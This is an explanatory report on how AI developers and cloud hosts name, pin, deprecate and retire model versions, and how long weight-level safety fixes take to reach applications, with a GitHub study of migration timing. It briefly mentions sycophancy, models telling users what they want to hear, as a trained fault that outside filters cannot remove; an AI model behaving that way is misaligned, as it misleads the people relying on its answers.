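# Pinned model versions, retirement schedules and the delay before safety fixes reach users

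## How a model version is named, pinned and replaced

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output is close to what the developer wants, and the developer then saves them. The saved weights largely determine how readily the model flatters, which requests it refuses and how it replies to someone in distress. To change such a trait at its root, the developer has to train the model further and save a new set of weights.

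Most businesses that build on these models never hold the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others run the models on their servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Each API call to a language model contains the text to process, some settings and the name of a model. The server looks up the name, runs the text through the corresponding weights and returns the result. A customer-service bot or a note-taking tool may make thousands of these calls a day.

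A dated snapshot is a name that refers to one saved set of weights and usually contains the release date, as in `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. An alias is a name without a date, such as `gpt-4o-mini-tts`, which the model's developer can point to a newer snapshot. Pinning means using a dated snapshot's name in an application so that it keeps calling that version.

A pinned model name does not need a date. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every model from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards has a dateless name, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, that refers to one fixed snapshot. The company calls it a common misconception that these names point to the newest version. For older models, the short name is an alias, so `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the latest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Customers cannot always look up whether a name is fixed or an alias. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall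 (2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned names, five documented a name that customers can pin, and only two published the snapshots their aliases currently point to.

### Two callers and one new release

OpenAI's text-to-speech model `gpt-4o-mini-tts` has been through nearly the whole cycle of naming, pinning and replacement. Suppose two companies started using it in spring 2025. The first requested the dated snapshot `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20`, and the second requested the alias `gpt-4o-mini-tts`. At that point, both received audio from the same weights.

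OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of a new snapshot, `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-12-15`, on 15 December 2025. Anyone could request it by its full name, but nothing changed for either caller that day. On 13 January 2026, 29 days later, OpenAI pointed the alias to the December snapshot. The second company then received audio from the new weights without changing its code. If it disliked the result, it could return to the old weights by writing the March name into its calls, since OpenAI still served that version. The first company noticed no change because it stayed on the old weights.

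OpenAI has since announced that the alias and both snapshots will stop working on 6 January 2027. The first company can therefore keep using the March weights for 387 days after their successor came out, compared with 29 days for the second. The December release improved voice quality and reliability, but a safety improvement released the same way would have reached the two companies on the same two dates.

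The alias looks more useful in this example than it usually is, because OpenAI issued the better weights as a new snapshot of the same model. Developers more often give a new generation a new name. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, followed by 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and several GPT-6 models, each as a separate product. The alias `gpt-5` did not move to any of them. OpenAI lists it beside a single snapshot, the one from August 2025, and will shut both down on 11 December 2026. Neither a company that writes `gpt-5` nor one that writes `gpt-5-2025-08-07` gets newer weights until somebody changes the name in its software, and both can put that off until the shutdown, 393 days after GPT-5.1 appeared.

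The difference between a general model name and a dated version can confuse customers. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a company running `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` in production asked whether the general name `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after the dated version was retired. OpenAI lists the same shutdown date for both.

Anthropic's older aliases also stay within one version number, and so do Google's. For example, `gemini-2.0-flash` still pointed to `gemini-2.0-flash-001` after Gemini 2.5 Flash came out. A few aliases move from one version number to another. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026 and had updated it four times by 7 October, but recommends other models for production use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name `deepseek-chat` for ten documented releases over nineteen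 months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. Anyone calling either alias would receive a fix soon after its release, along with every other change.

### From active to retired

A model version passes through a short series of states, and the developers define them in much the same way. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* distinguishes four:

- Active: Anthropic fully supports the model and recommends it.
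- Legacy: the model will receive no more updates, and Anthropic may deprecate it later.
- Deprecated: the model still works, but Anthropic has named a replacement and assigns a retirement date.
- Retired: requests to the model fail.

Anthropic's table of current and recent models uses only "active", "deprecated" and "retired". OpenAI has no legacy state and calls the retired state "shutdown". Deprecation is an announcement and does not change the model's answers. Anthropic deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026, and its dated snapshot remains available until 30 November, which gives a notice period (the time between deprecation and retirement) of two months.

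Callers who pin a model version don't have to migrate, meaning change their application to call a different version, until the pinned version is retired. After that, the application stops working unless the caller bought access through a host that moves customers automatically, an option Microsoft offers on its Azure cloud. In ordinary software, a developer who dislikes the new release of a component can keep a copy of the old one indefinitely. Kim (2026) points out in *When the Model Retires*, a study of code changes on GitHub, that customers don't have this choice with a retired model because they never had a copy.

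Kim also found that in 94% of migrations away from retired models, programmers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into the program. Changing the name is a small edit, but someone has to know it is due, and the application needs a new release.

### Why application developers pin

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* strongly recommends that customers pin production applications to specific snapshots, because even snapshots of one model family can produce different results. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, a 2025 overview, gave the same advice. Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, and considered them useful for experiments but unsuitable for production.

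The reason for the advice is that a new version is rarely better at everything. In a 2023 blog post, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI explained that it allowed pinning because most metrics had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". A company with one narrow task cares about performance on that task. It has usually spent weeks adjusting its prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with each request, until the output was in the right form, so the prompt suits the version it was tested on.

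Researchers pin model versions so that their results can be reproduced. When GPT-5 came out, its fast chat version had only a moving name. *Feature Request*, another forum post, asked OpenAI for a dated version so that the model's behaviour would not change after results were published. A second user there had found after much trial and error that the chat version suited his purpose best, but he had no way to pin it.

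Pinning also matters for products that need approval. A bank that tested a complaint-sorting tool for errors and bias, or a hospital that compared a summariser with its doctors' notes, has evidence only about the weights it tested. If the product calls an alias and the alias moves to a new version, the approval refers to a model the product no longer uses. Software engineers have begun to treat an unpinned call as a defect for similar reasons. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) includes "No Model Version Pinning" in a catalogue of nine poor coding practices.

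Safety is one fair reason to pin a version. A customer who has checked how a version handles dangerous requests has some reason to prefer it to one that nobody in the company has checked. The argument would be stronger if customers could also match the developers' own safety tests to the snapshot they call. Abraham and Bucknall sampled nine developers and found that only Anthropic named the tested snapshot in a form that a customer can call. They gave Anthropic only partial credit.

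### Fixes in the weights and safeguards around them

Pinning delays weight-level safety fixes, which are made by training and exist only in the new model's parameters. It does not delay external safeguards, which work outside the weights, because the developer can add them to a model that is already in service. Examples include a classifier (a smaller model that scores text as harmful or harmless), a filter on certain content, and a ban on an abusive account.

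In 2025 OpenAI used both kinds of change to try to make ChatGPT respond better to people in acute distress. It first used a router, a component that picks a model for each message, to send such conversations to the slower reasoning models. On 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company began replacing GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, with a version trained to recognise signs of distress and guide people towards real-world help. OpenAI said that the retrained Instant did as well as the reasoning model on these conversations, and the router began sending them to Instant. The routing changed no weights, but the retraining did, so a caller who stays with the earlier weights does not get the retrained model.

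Safeguards outside the weights can change while the model name in the request stays the same. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model name, but it may update other parts, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word). It warns that these updates occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. Safeguards can also differ between sellers of the same model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies content filtering to GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not.

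*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make an existing model safer between major releases. The method puts a short trained prefix, a string of extra parameters, in front of every input so that the model behaves more like a safer reference model. For Meta's open-weight LLaMA-2, the prefix added 0.003% to the number of parameters. The paper reports gains comparable to those of better-aligned models on toxicity, bias and refusal of harmful requests. But because the prefix changes how the model handles every input, it comes close to being a new version for a customer who pinned to keep behaviour constant.

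| Change | New weights needed? | Can the developer put it in front of an old model? |
|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy, better judgement about refusals, recognition of distress, all learned in training | Yes | No; the caller has to migrate |
| Learned prefix on every input | No | Yes in principle, at the price of changed behaviour throughout |
| New standing instructions (system prompt) | No | Yes in the developer's own app; API customers mostly write their own |
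| Classifier or filter on inputs and outputs | No | Yes |
| Routing sensitive conversations to a safer model | No, if a safer model exists | Yes in an app; for an API customer it would override the model requested |
| Monitoring, blocked requests, account bans | No | Yes |

External safeguards are good at stopping things that a classifier can recognise, such as instructions for making a weapon. They work less well against faults spread across thousands of ordinary answers, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, because a filter would have no reason to block any one of those answers. Nobody can remove such faults from outside the model, so they matter more the longer old weights stay in use.

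### App users and API customers

People who use a developer's own app do not choose dated snapshots. The developer sets the model name on its own servers and can change it for everyone. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, it told users that their existing conversations would continue automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI can also reverse a change quickly. In June 2025 it began withdrawing an o4-mini snapshot less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring showed a rise in content flags.

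OpenAI sometimes retires models more slowly. When it decided in May 2026 to drop o3 from ChatGPT, it gave paying users 90 days before the removal. It did this as a courtesy, and it set the date alone.

API customers switch to new versions themselves, and the same model families stay available to them much longer than in ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 will stay in the API until 1 April 2027, 386 days after it left ChatGPT. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and its remaining dated snapshots will stay in the API until 14 January 2027, 335 days later. GPT-5 left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o and will stay in the API for 301 days after that. These figures compare model families rather than identical weights, because none of the developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot used.

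API customers build products for other people, such as shoppers using a support bot or pupils using a tutoring app. These users did not pin the model version and often cannot tell which model is answering them. Whether a weight-level fix reaches them depends on a programmer at the company that built the product, who may have good reasons to wait or may not know the fix exists.

Published shutdown dates limit how long customers can keep using an old model version. A customer can switch on any day before then, and one whose software breaks at the shutdown may not return for weeks. The effect on safety depends on how long the old version stays in use after a better one exists, and on how much of the traffic it still receives during that time.

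## What the published retirement rules allow

Developers publish their retirement rules next to lists of dates. So do Microsoft and Amazon, which run other companies' models on their own clouds and sell them under their own terms. Most of the rules below are from autumn 2026, but Microsoft's are from April and Google Cloud's from May of that year.

| Seller and type of model | Minimum notice or guaranteed life | What a request gets after retirement |
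|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months' notice | An error |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months' notice | An error |
| OpenAI, previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks | An error |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days' notice, and a "not sooner than" date for each active model | An error |
| Google's Gemini API, stable models | No fixed period in the release notes | An error or, since October 2026 for several models, an answer from a newer model |
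| Google Cloud, stable models | Retirement date follows once the next stable version is out; no new users in the last month | An error |
| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI models | 2 weeks' notice before a new default version | An error or a newer version, depending on the customer's setting |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched before 7 September 2026 | 12 months on the service; 6 months' notice | An error |
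| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since then | 6 months' or 45 days' notice, depending on the model | An error |

### OpenAI's three periods and its safety exception

OpenAI's six-month rule covers generally available models, its ordinary finished releases. The company defines specialised variants only by example: chat versions such as `gpt-5.1-chat-latest`, Codex versions for programming, and deep-research versions. Previews have "preview" in their names, and OpenAI advises against building critical products on them unless the customer can switch models at short notice.

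These categories can change. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* had no separate period for image models, and those OpenAI had deprecated in June had 182 days. By mid-November, OpenAI had added image models to the three-month group and given `gpt-image-2` 92 days.

All three periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". OpenAI does not define how serious a concern must be or how short the notice can become. In August it also promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but it had removed that sentence by November. The exception allows OpenAI to retire a faulty model quickly but does not require it to. In its list of retirements since 2025, OpenAI attributes none to the exception.

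### Anthropic's notice and its earliest dates

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and its deprecations page contains no safety exception. Anthropic also publishes a date for each active model before which it does not expect to retire that model. The newest models have dates in September and October 2027. Anthropic heads the column "tentative retirement date". TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a calendar compiled on 13 November, warns that a "not sooner than" date is only the earliest point at which a model could be retired.

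For a new model, this earliest date is a stronger guarantee than the 60 days' notice. It lets customers stay on the model for about a year, even if Anthropic releases a safer one sooner. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for almost exactly a year. Its identifier contains the date 5 August 2025, and Anthropic retired it on 5 August 2026 after 61 days' notice.

A notice period also starts only when the developer chooses to announce a retirement. OpenAI deprecated GPT-5 on 11 June 2026, 210 days after GPT-5.1 came out, and gave 183 days' notice. Among the rules in the table, only Google Cloud's link the announcement to the release of a successor, and they set no deadline for the announcement.

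### Notice in practice

The published histories show how the developers' actions compared with the rules. The next table lists the main language model retirements since mid-2025, with the number of days between announcement and shutdown.

| Shutdown | Developer | Models | Announced | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 14 April 2025 | 91 |
| 21 July 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 2, 2.1 and 3 Sonnet | 21 January 2025 | 181 |
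| 28 July 2025 | OpenAI | o1-preview | 28 April 2025 | 91 |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 28 April 2025 | 182 |
| 28 October 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both snapshots | 13 August 2025 | 76 |
| 5 January 2026 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 30 June 2025 | 189 |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI | `chatgpt-4o-latest` | 18 November 2025 | 91 |
| 19 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 114 |
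| 19 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 December 2025 | 62 |
| 9 March 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro preview | 26 February 2026 | 11 |
| 26 March 2026 | OpenAI | Early GPT-4 snapshots | 26 September 2025 | 181 |
| 20 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | 19 February 2026 | 60 |
| 1 June 2026 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | 18 February 2026 | 103 |
| 15 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 62 |
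| 23 July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5 chat, Codex and deep-research variants | 22 April 2026 | 92 |
| 5 August 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 61 |
| 8 October 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash (rerouted) | 8 October 2026 | 0 |
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini | 22 April 2026 | 184 |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 61 |
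| 1 December 2026 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash (rerouted) | 2 November 2026 | 29 |
| 11 December 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5 family, o3 and o3-pro | 11 June 2026 | 183 |
| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | 14 October 2026 | 92 |
| 1 April 2027 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 182 |

Anthropic has kept its promise of at least 60 days' notice in all ten of its retirement announcements since September 2024, with notice periods of 60 to 189 days. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet each had about six months, but the five announcements since December 2025 each gave only 60 to 62 days. A customer who plans a migration around the earlier, longer notice periods will now run out of time.

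OpenAI usually gives about one of its two minimum notice periods, roughly 180 or 90 days. It sometimes gives more, as in September 2025, when it gave 367 days' notice for a few very old models, including `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`.

Anthropic and OpenAI both open their deprecation pages by describing newer models as safer and more capable, but the reasons they give for retiring old ones are practical. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. OpenAI cited declining usage in September 2025. In April 2026 it wanted to improve reliability and simplify model selection, according to an email relayed in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum. Neither company's ordinary rules give customers less time on a model because it has a known weakness.

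### The short notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that the last two GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both would stop working on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, but the rule for generally available models requires six.

OpenAI's written categories do not account for this. None of the five snapshots has "preview" in its name, and none resembles OpenAI's examples of specialised variants. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI deprecated `gpt-5.3-codex`, which it uses as an example of the three-month group, with 182 days' notice. The only explanation left in the published rules is the exception for safety or compliance, but OpenAI's entry for the five snapshots lists only a replacement (`gpt-6-luna`) and two dates, and gives no reason.

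OpenAI may have applied the exception without saying so, or it may have departed from its own rule. The second seems somewhat more likely, because on 1 October OpenAI also gave its text-to-speech models only 97 days' notice. In August it had given Whisper and its other transcription models 184 days. Either way, customers cannot rely on six months' notice.

OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a deprecated model, but the people who depend on it may be using it through someone else's software. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warned website owners that the AI plugin in their content-management system might run on GPT-4o mini, and explained how to check.

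OpenAI's records also conflict in places. Its August history lists `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20`, the older speech snapshot in the two-company example above, as shut down on 23 July 2026. In November, OpenAI listed the same snapshot as working until 6 January 2027. If the July date is right, the company that pinned it could stay on the old weights for 220 days after the new snapshot came out, not 387. The August history also gives two shutdown dates for `gpt-4-1106-preview`, seven months apart.

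### Google's rerouted names

Google sells the same Gemini models through the Gemini API and through Google Cloud. On Google Cloud, a pinned stable model keeps its weights until it retires, after which requests to it typically return an error. Google retired both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro there exactly one year after their release.

In the Gemini API, aliases ending in "latest" move between model generations. For example, `gemini-flash-latest` switched to a Gemini 3 preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Anyone calling that alias has agreed to such changes. In October, however, Google began doing something similar with names that contain a version number, which customers had reason to think were fixed.

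On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stable model that had been available for 56 days, and began sending all requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning. Requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash went to 3.6 Flash, although 3.7 and 3.8 were already out, so automatic redirects do not always lead to the newest model.

On 18 September Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, but wrote that the models were not deprecated. On 2 November it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash and said it would start rerouting requests on 1 December. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such notices, requests for 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash and be billed at 3.8 Flash prices. TecAdmin lists Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the destination for 2.5 Flash requests.

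Rerouting brings weight-level fixes to customers who would otherwise have stayed on the old version. Callers of Gemini 3.7 Flash moved to the next version 36 days after its release, whether or not they had read the notice. However, this means a version number in the Gemini API no longer guarantees particular weights. An application that a customer tested on Gemini 3.7 Flash keeps working, but on a model the customer may not have tested, and because no error appears, the customer may not notice the change.

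Google gives little notice before it retires preview models. It gave between 11 and 42 days for those it retired between December 2025 and October 2026. The Gemini 3 Pro preview had the shortest notice and was available for 111 days, after which its name pointed to the Gemini 3.1 Pro preview.

### Microsoft's upgrade settings

Microsoft leaves the choice between an error and an automatic move to the customer. A customer on its Azure cloud creates a deployment, which is its own named connection to a model, and picks one of three settings:

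- Opt out of automatic upgrades. The deployment stays on its version until retirement, and then returns errors until somebody changes it.
- Upgrade when a new default version becomes available. Microsoft moves the deployment when it changes the default, after at least two weeks' notice.
- Upgrade when the current version expires. The deployment stays on its version until retirement, and Microsoft then moves it to the next available one.

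Customers can change the setting later. After an upgrade, they can go back to the old version until it retires. These rules cover standard deployments; Microsoft handles deployments with reserved capacity separately.

The second setting can be the quickest way to receive a fix within one model name. In Microsoft's example, GPT-4o deployments on the August 2024 snapshot moved automatically to the November 2024 one. But in June 2026 Microsoft listed only one version of GPT-5, the original from August 2025, and treated GPT-5.1 as a separate model. With no new default version of GPT-5 to move to, customers on the second and third settings would all stay on the August 2025 weights until retirement. Microsoft had not yet listed a replacement for GPT-5, so they could not yet test the model that would take over.

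The replacements Microsoft did recommend were not always lasting. It planned to retire GPT-4o mini on 1 October 2026 and suggested GPT-4.1 mini instead, but the same list had GPT-4.1 mini retiring 13 days later, on 14 October. For GPT-4o it suggested GPT-5.1, which was by then several releases old.

In a July 2025 list, Microsoft marked GPT-4.5 preview as having no automatic upgrades and noted that some models are retired without a deprecation period.

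### Amazon's Legacy period

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from many developers through a service called Bedrock, and never moves customers to another model automatically. When the notice period before a model's end of life starts, AWS puts the model in a state called Legacy, which corresponds to what OpenAI and Anthropic call deprecated. New customers can then no longer start using the model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without a request.

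AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* contains the rules for models launched before 7 September 2026. These stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months and spend at least six months in Legacy. After the first three of those months, the model's developer may raise the price for customers who remain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how this works, and how far a host's dates can differ from the developer's own:

1. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on its own API on 30 November.
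2. On 8 October AWS moved it into Legacy on Bedrock and closed it to new customers.
3. On 30 November the model stops on Anthropic's API. Customers on Bedrock notice no change.
4. On 8 January 2027 the period in which Anthropic may charge more begins.
5. On 8 April 2027 requests on Bedrock fail, 129 days after they failed at Anthropic.

For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* replaces these uniform terms with a date and a notice period on each model's information card. Most models get six months in Legacy and the others get 45 days, which is less than Anthropic's minimum. The newer policy drops the general 12-month guarantee and the stage with higher prices.

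AWS names one exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. On Bedrock, the model follows OpenAI's own retirement terms, including the faster timeline for safety or compliance, and has no separate minimum period. If OpenAI withdrew it early for safety, AWS's terms would not keep it available longer.

AWS also departs from its six-month rule in some places. In October 2026 it moved five older Claude models into Legacy in several of its data-centre Regions, and their end of life followed 31 to 43 days later. Most of these Regions, including Mumbai, Singapore and São Paulo, are outside the United States and the European Union. AWS publishes no explanation. Customers there may have expected this, since Claude 3 Haiku had been in Legacy elsewhere since March.

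### One model, several last days

A model can remain available to paying customers on another platform after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on its own API on 21 July 2025, but the model's end of life in AWS's Canadian Region was 27 November 2026, 494 days later. A company that pinned it there could go that whole period without moving to a later Sonnet model.

A host's retirement date can also come before the developer's. In June 2026 Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4o on 1 October and GPT-4.1 on 14 October, about three months before the date OpenAI eventually set for both. But Microsoft planned to retire GPT-5 on 6 February 2027, 57 days after OpenAI's date.

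Microsoft's list had GPT-5.2 retiring on 12 December 2026, before the older GPT-5.1 on 15 May 2027, because Microsoft allowed GPT-5.2 only 12 months from release and GPT-5.1 about 18. OpenAI had set no shutdown date for GPT-5.2 by 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

Retirement dates also differ between Google's two services. Google shut down `text-embedding-004`, a model that turns text into numbers for search, on the Gemini API on 14 January 2026, but set its shutdown on Google Cloud for 1 April 2027.

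A developer's published retirement date applies only to the platforms it controls. Anthropic states that its dates cover its own API, the version of its platform that it operates on AWS, and Microsoft's Foundry, while Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own.

### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning means training a developer's model further on a customer's own examples, such as past support tickets with good answers. This produces a separate set of weights based on one version of the model, so safety improvements in later versions do not carry over. To get them, the customer has to fine-tune the later model from the start, if the seller allows it.

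At OpenAI, fine-tuned versions shut down with the model they were based on. The retirements of 23 October 2026 therefore included fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) pointed out that the chance to train a replacement was also ending. OpenAI has been closing its self-service fine-tuning in stages:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
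- From 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not train another.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to start new training jobs.

Fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models stop working eight days after that last date. A customer who has not trained a replacement by then has to switch to an ordinary model with a written prompt, or leave OpenAI.

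Even users who retrain may soon have to do so again. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 nano as the new base for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano. It has since scheduled GPT-5.4 nano, including fine-tuned versions, for shutdown on 1 April 2027, 160 days after the October retirement.

Microsoft lets customers run fine-tuned models for a year after it retires the base model. It planned to retire the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on 1 October 2026 but to keep deployments fine-tuned from it running until 1 October 2027, when the underlying weights will be more than three years old. OpenAI stops running fine-tuned versions of the same snapshot 260 days earlier. On Bedrock, customers who customised a model before it entered Legacy status can keep using their version and create new on-demand deployments of it, but AWS accepts no new fine-tuning jobs on the base model.

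### Use of each version

None of these documents gives the number of customers or requests on each version. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently know who is using a deprecated model, since both email those customers. Anthropic also lets each customer export its own usage by model and by API key, the code that identifies a calling application. This helps a company find forgotten calls to an old version, but outsiders cannot see the total. OpenAI's model list, which customers' software can query, includes shutdown dates but no traffic figures.

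When OpenAI deprecated a group of old models in September 2025, it said their usage was declining but gave no number. In January 2026, it said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. That figure is a poor guide to API usage, because ChatGPT users had to select GPT-4o deliberately, while an application pinned to it keeps using it by default.

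## When applications move off a retiring model

Without usage figures from model developers, evidence on migration has to come from the public history of software projects and from companies that route requests to models from many developers.

Kim's study uses the first kind. Programmers store code on GitHub, where each saved change, called a commit, has a date and a short message. A commit with a message such as "replace retired claude-3-haiku" shows when one application changed models. Kim collected thousands of these messages and compared their dates with the developers' announcement and shutdown dates.

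### How Kim counted migrations

Kim ran 22 searches over commits from 2024 to September 2026, each combining the names of retired models or services with words such as "deprecated", "migrate" or "shutdown". Removing duplicates and forks (copies of other people's projects) left 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects.

Kim then matched the commits to a table of 46 official retirements: 30 by OpenAI, nine by Anthropic and seven by Google. A commit matched if its message named the retired model and described a move away from it. Kim dropped commits made more than 30 days before the announcement, commits made by automatic update tools, and commits whose messages described a move to the retired model. This left 5,139 commits. The timing results use the 3,933 that concern models already shut down.

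A text search makes mistakes, so two graduate researchers from Kim's group independently read 300 of the matched commits, 50 from before the shutdown and 50 from after it for each of the three developers. They agreed closely on five of the six things they recorded, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) of 0.89 to 0.95. They judged only 62% of the commits to be migrations. Most of the others updated a list of available models or mentioned the model's name for an unrelated reason.

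False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, which made early migration look more common than it was. Kim corrected for this by multiplying the number of commits in each group by the share the coders accepted. The correction is largest for Google, where it raises the share of commits made after the shutdown from 47% to 64%. Of every 100 matched Google commits, 53 came before the shutdown and 47 after. The coders accepted 24% of the early commits and 48% of the late ones, leaving about 13 early and 23 late.

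### Four in five migrations came after the shutdown

Across all three developers, 72% of the matched commits came after the shutdown date. After the correction, Kim estimates that 82% of genuine migrations did (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%). The median commit came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the late migrations, 9% came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

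Requests to a retired model fail, so an application that migrated late was broken or idle in the meantime rather than still using the old weights. More important for the spread of safety fixes, most of these applications still had the old model's name in their code on its last day. Few had migrated in response to the deprecation notice, and the shutdown ended the others' use of the old version.

Some late applications had not broken. The coders classed 40% of genuine late migrations as repairs to a product in use, 45% as planned changes with no failure mentioned, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Kim suggests that some applications were not in active use, that some shutdowns were gradual, and that some programmers did not mention the failure in their message.

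Some customers may also have bought the model from another seller. Kim used the developers' own retirement dates, but AWS kept selling Claude 3 Haiku for months after Anthropic retired it in April 2026. An AWS customer could have switched in June without any interruption and still been counted as late. If only the 40% are certain failures, about a third of all genuine migrations were repairs after a shutdown, which is a safer estimate of how many applications broke than 82%.

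In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the program had hidden the failure from its owner by catching the error and showing something else, such as an apology or an empty result. One app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Another project's AI analysis failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash. Model developers email their warnings to the account that created the API key, and that account may belong to a contractor. Several programmers first learned of a retirement from the error message.

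Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. The uncorrected late share was 72% for projects with no stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 74% for those with 100 or more. Kim thought catalogues of models might distort this comparison, but removing them and applying the correction gave a late share of 80% to 82% at every level of popularity.

Experience did not help much either. Among the 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, the late share was 73% at both the first retirement and later ones. With so few projects, the true change could be up to 13 percentage points in either direction. The projects did fix later failures sooner, at a median of 22 days after the shutdown, down from 45.

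### Whether longer notice helps

Kim estimates that the late share was 89% for Anthropic, 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Anthropic mostly gave about two months' notice. The next table lists the retirements with at least 20 commits. Its shares appear to be uncorrected, since the Gemini figure equals Google's uncorrected 47%.

| Retired model or service | Notice (days) | Commits | After shutdown |
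|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| DALL-E 2 and 3 (OpenAI's image models) | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
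| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | At least 365, provisional | 1,053 | 47% |

Just over half of these commits concern Anthropic's models, so the overall 82% largely reflects Anthropic's short notices.

Kim used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a late migration (late migrations divided by early ones) change with the length of notice. Kim left out Google's retirements because their announcement dates were not available. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice period was −1.52, or −1.36 after the correction for false matches, so doubling the notice cuts the odds by about 60%. When Kim added Google, assuming a year's notice for its stable models, the coefficient shrank to −0.95.

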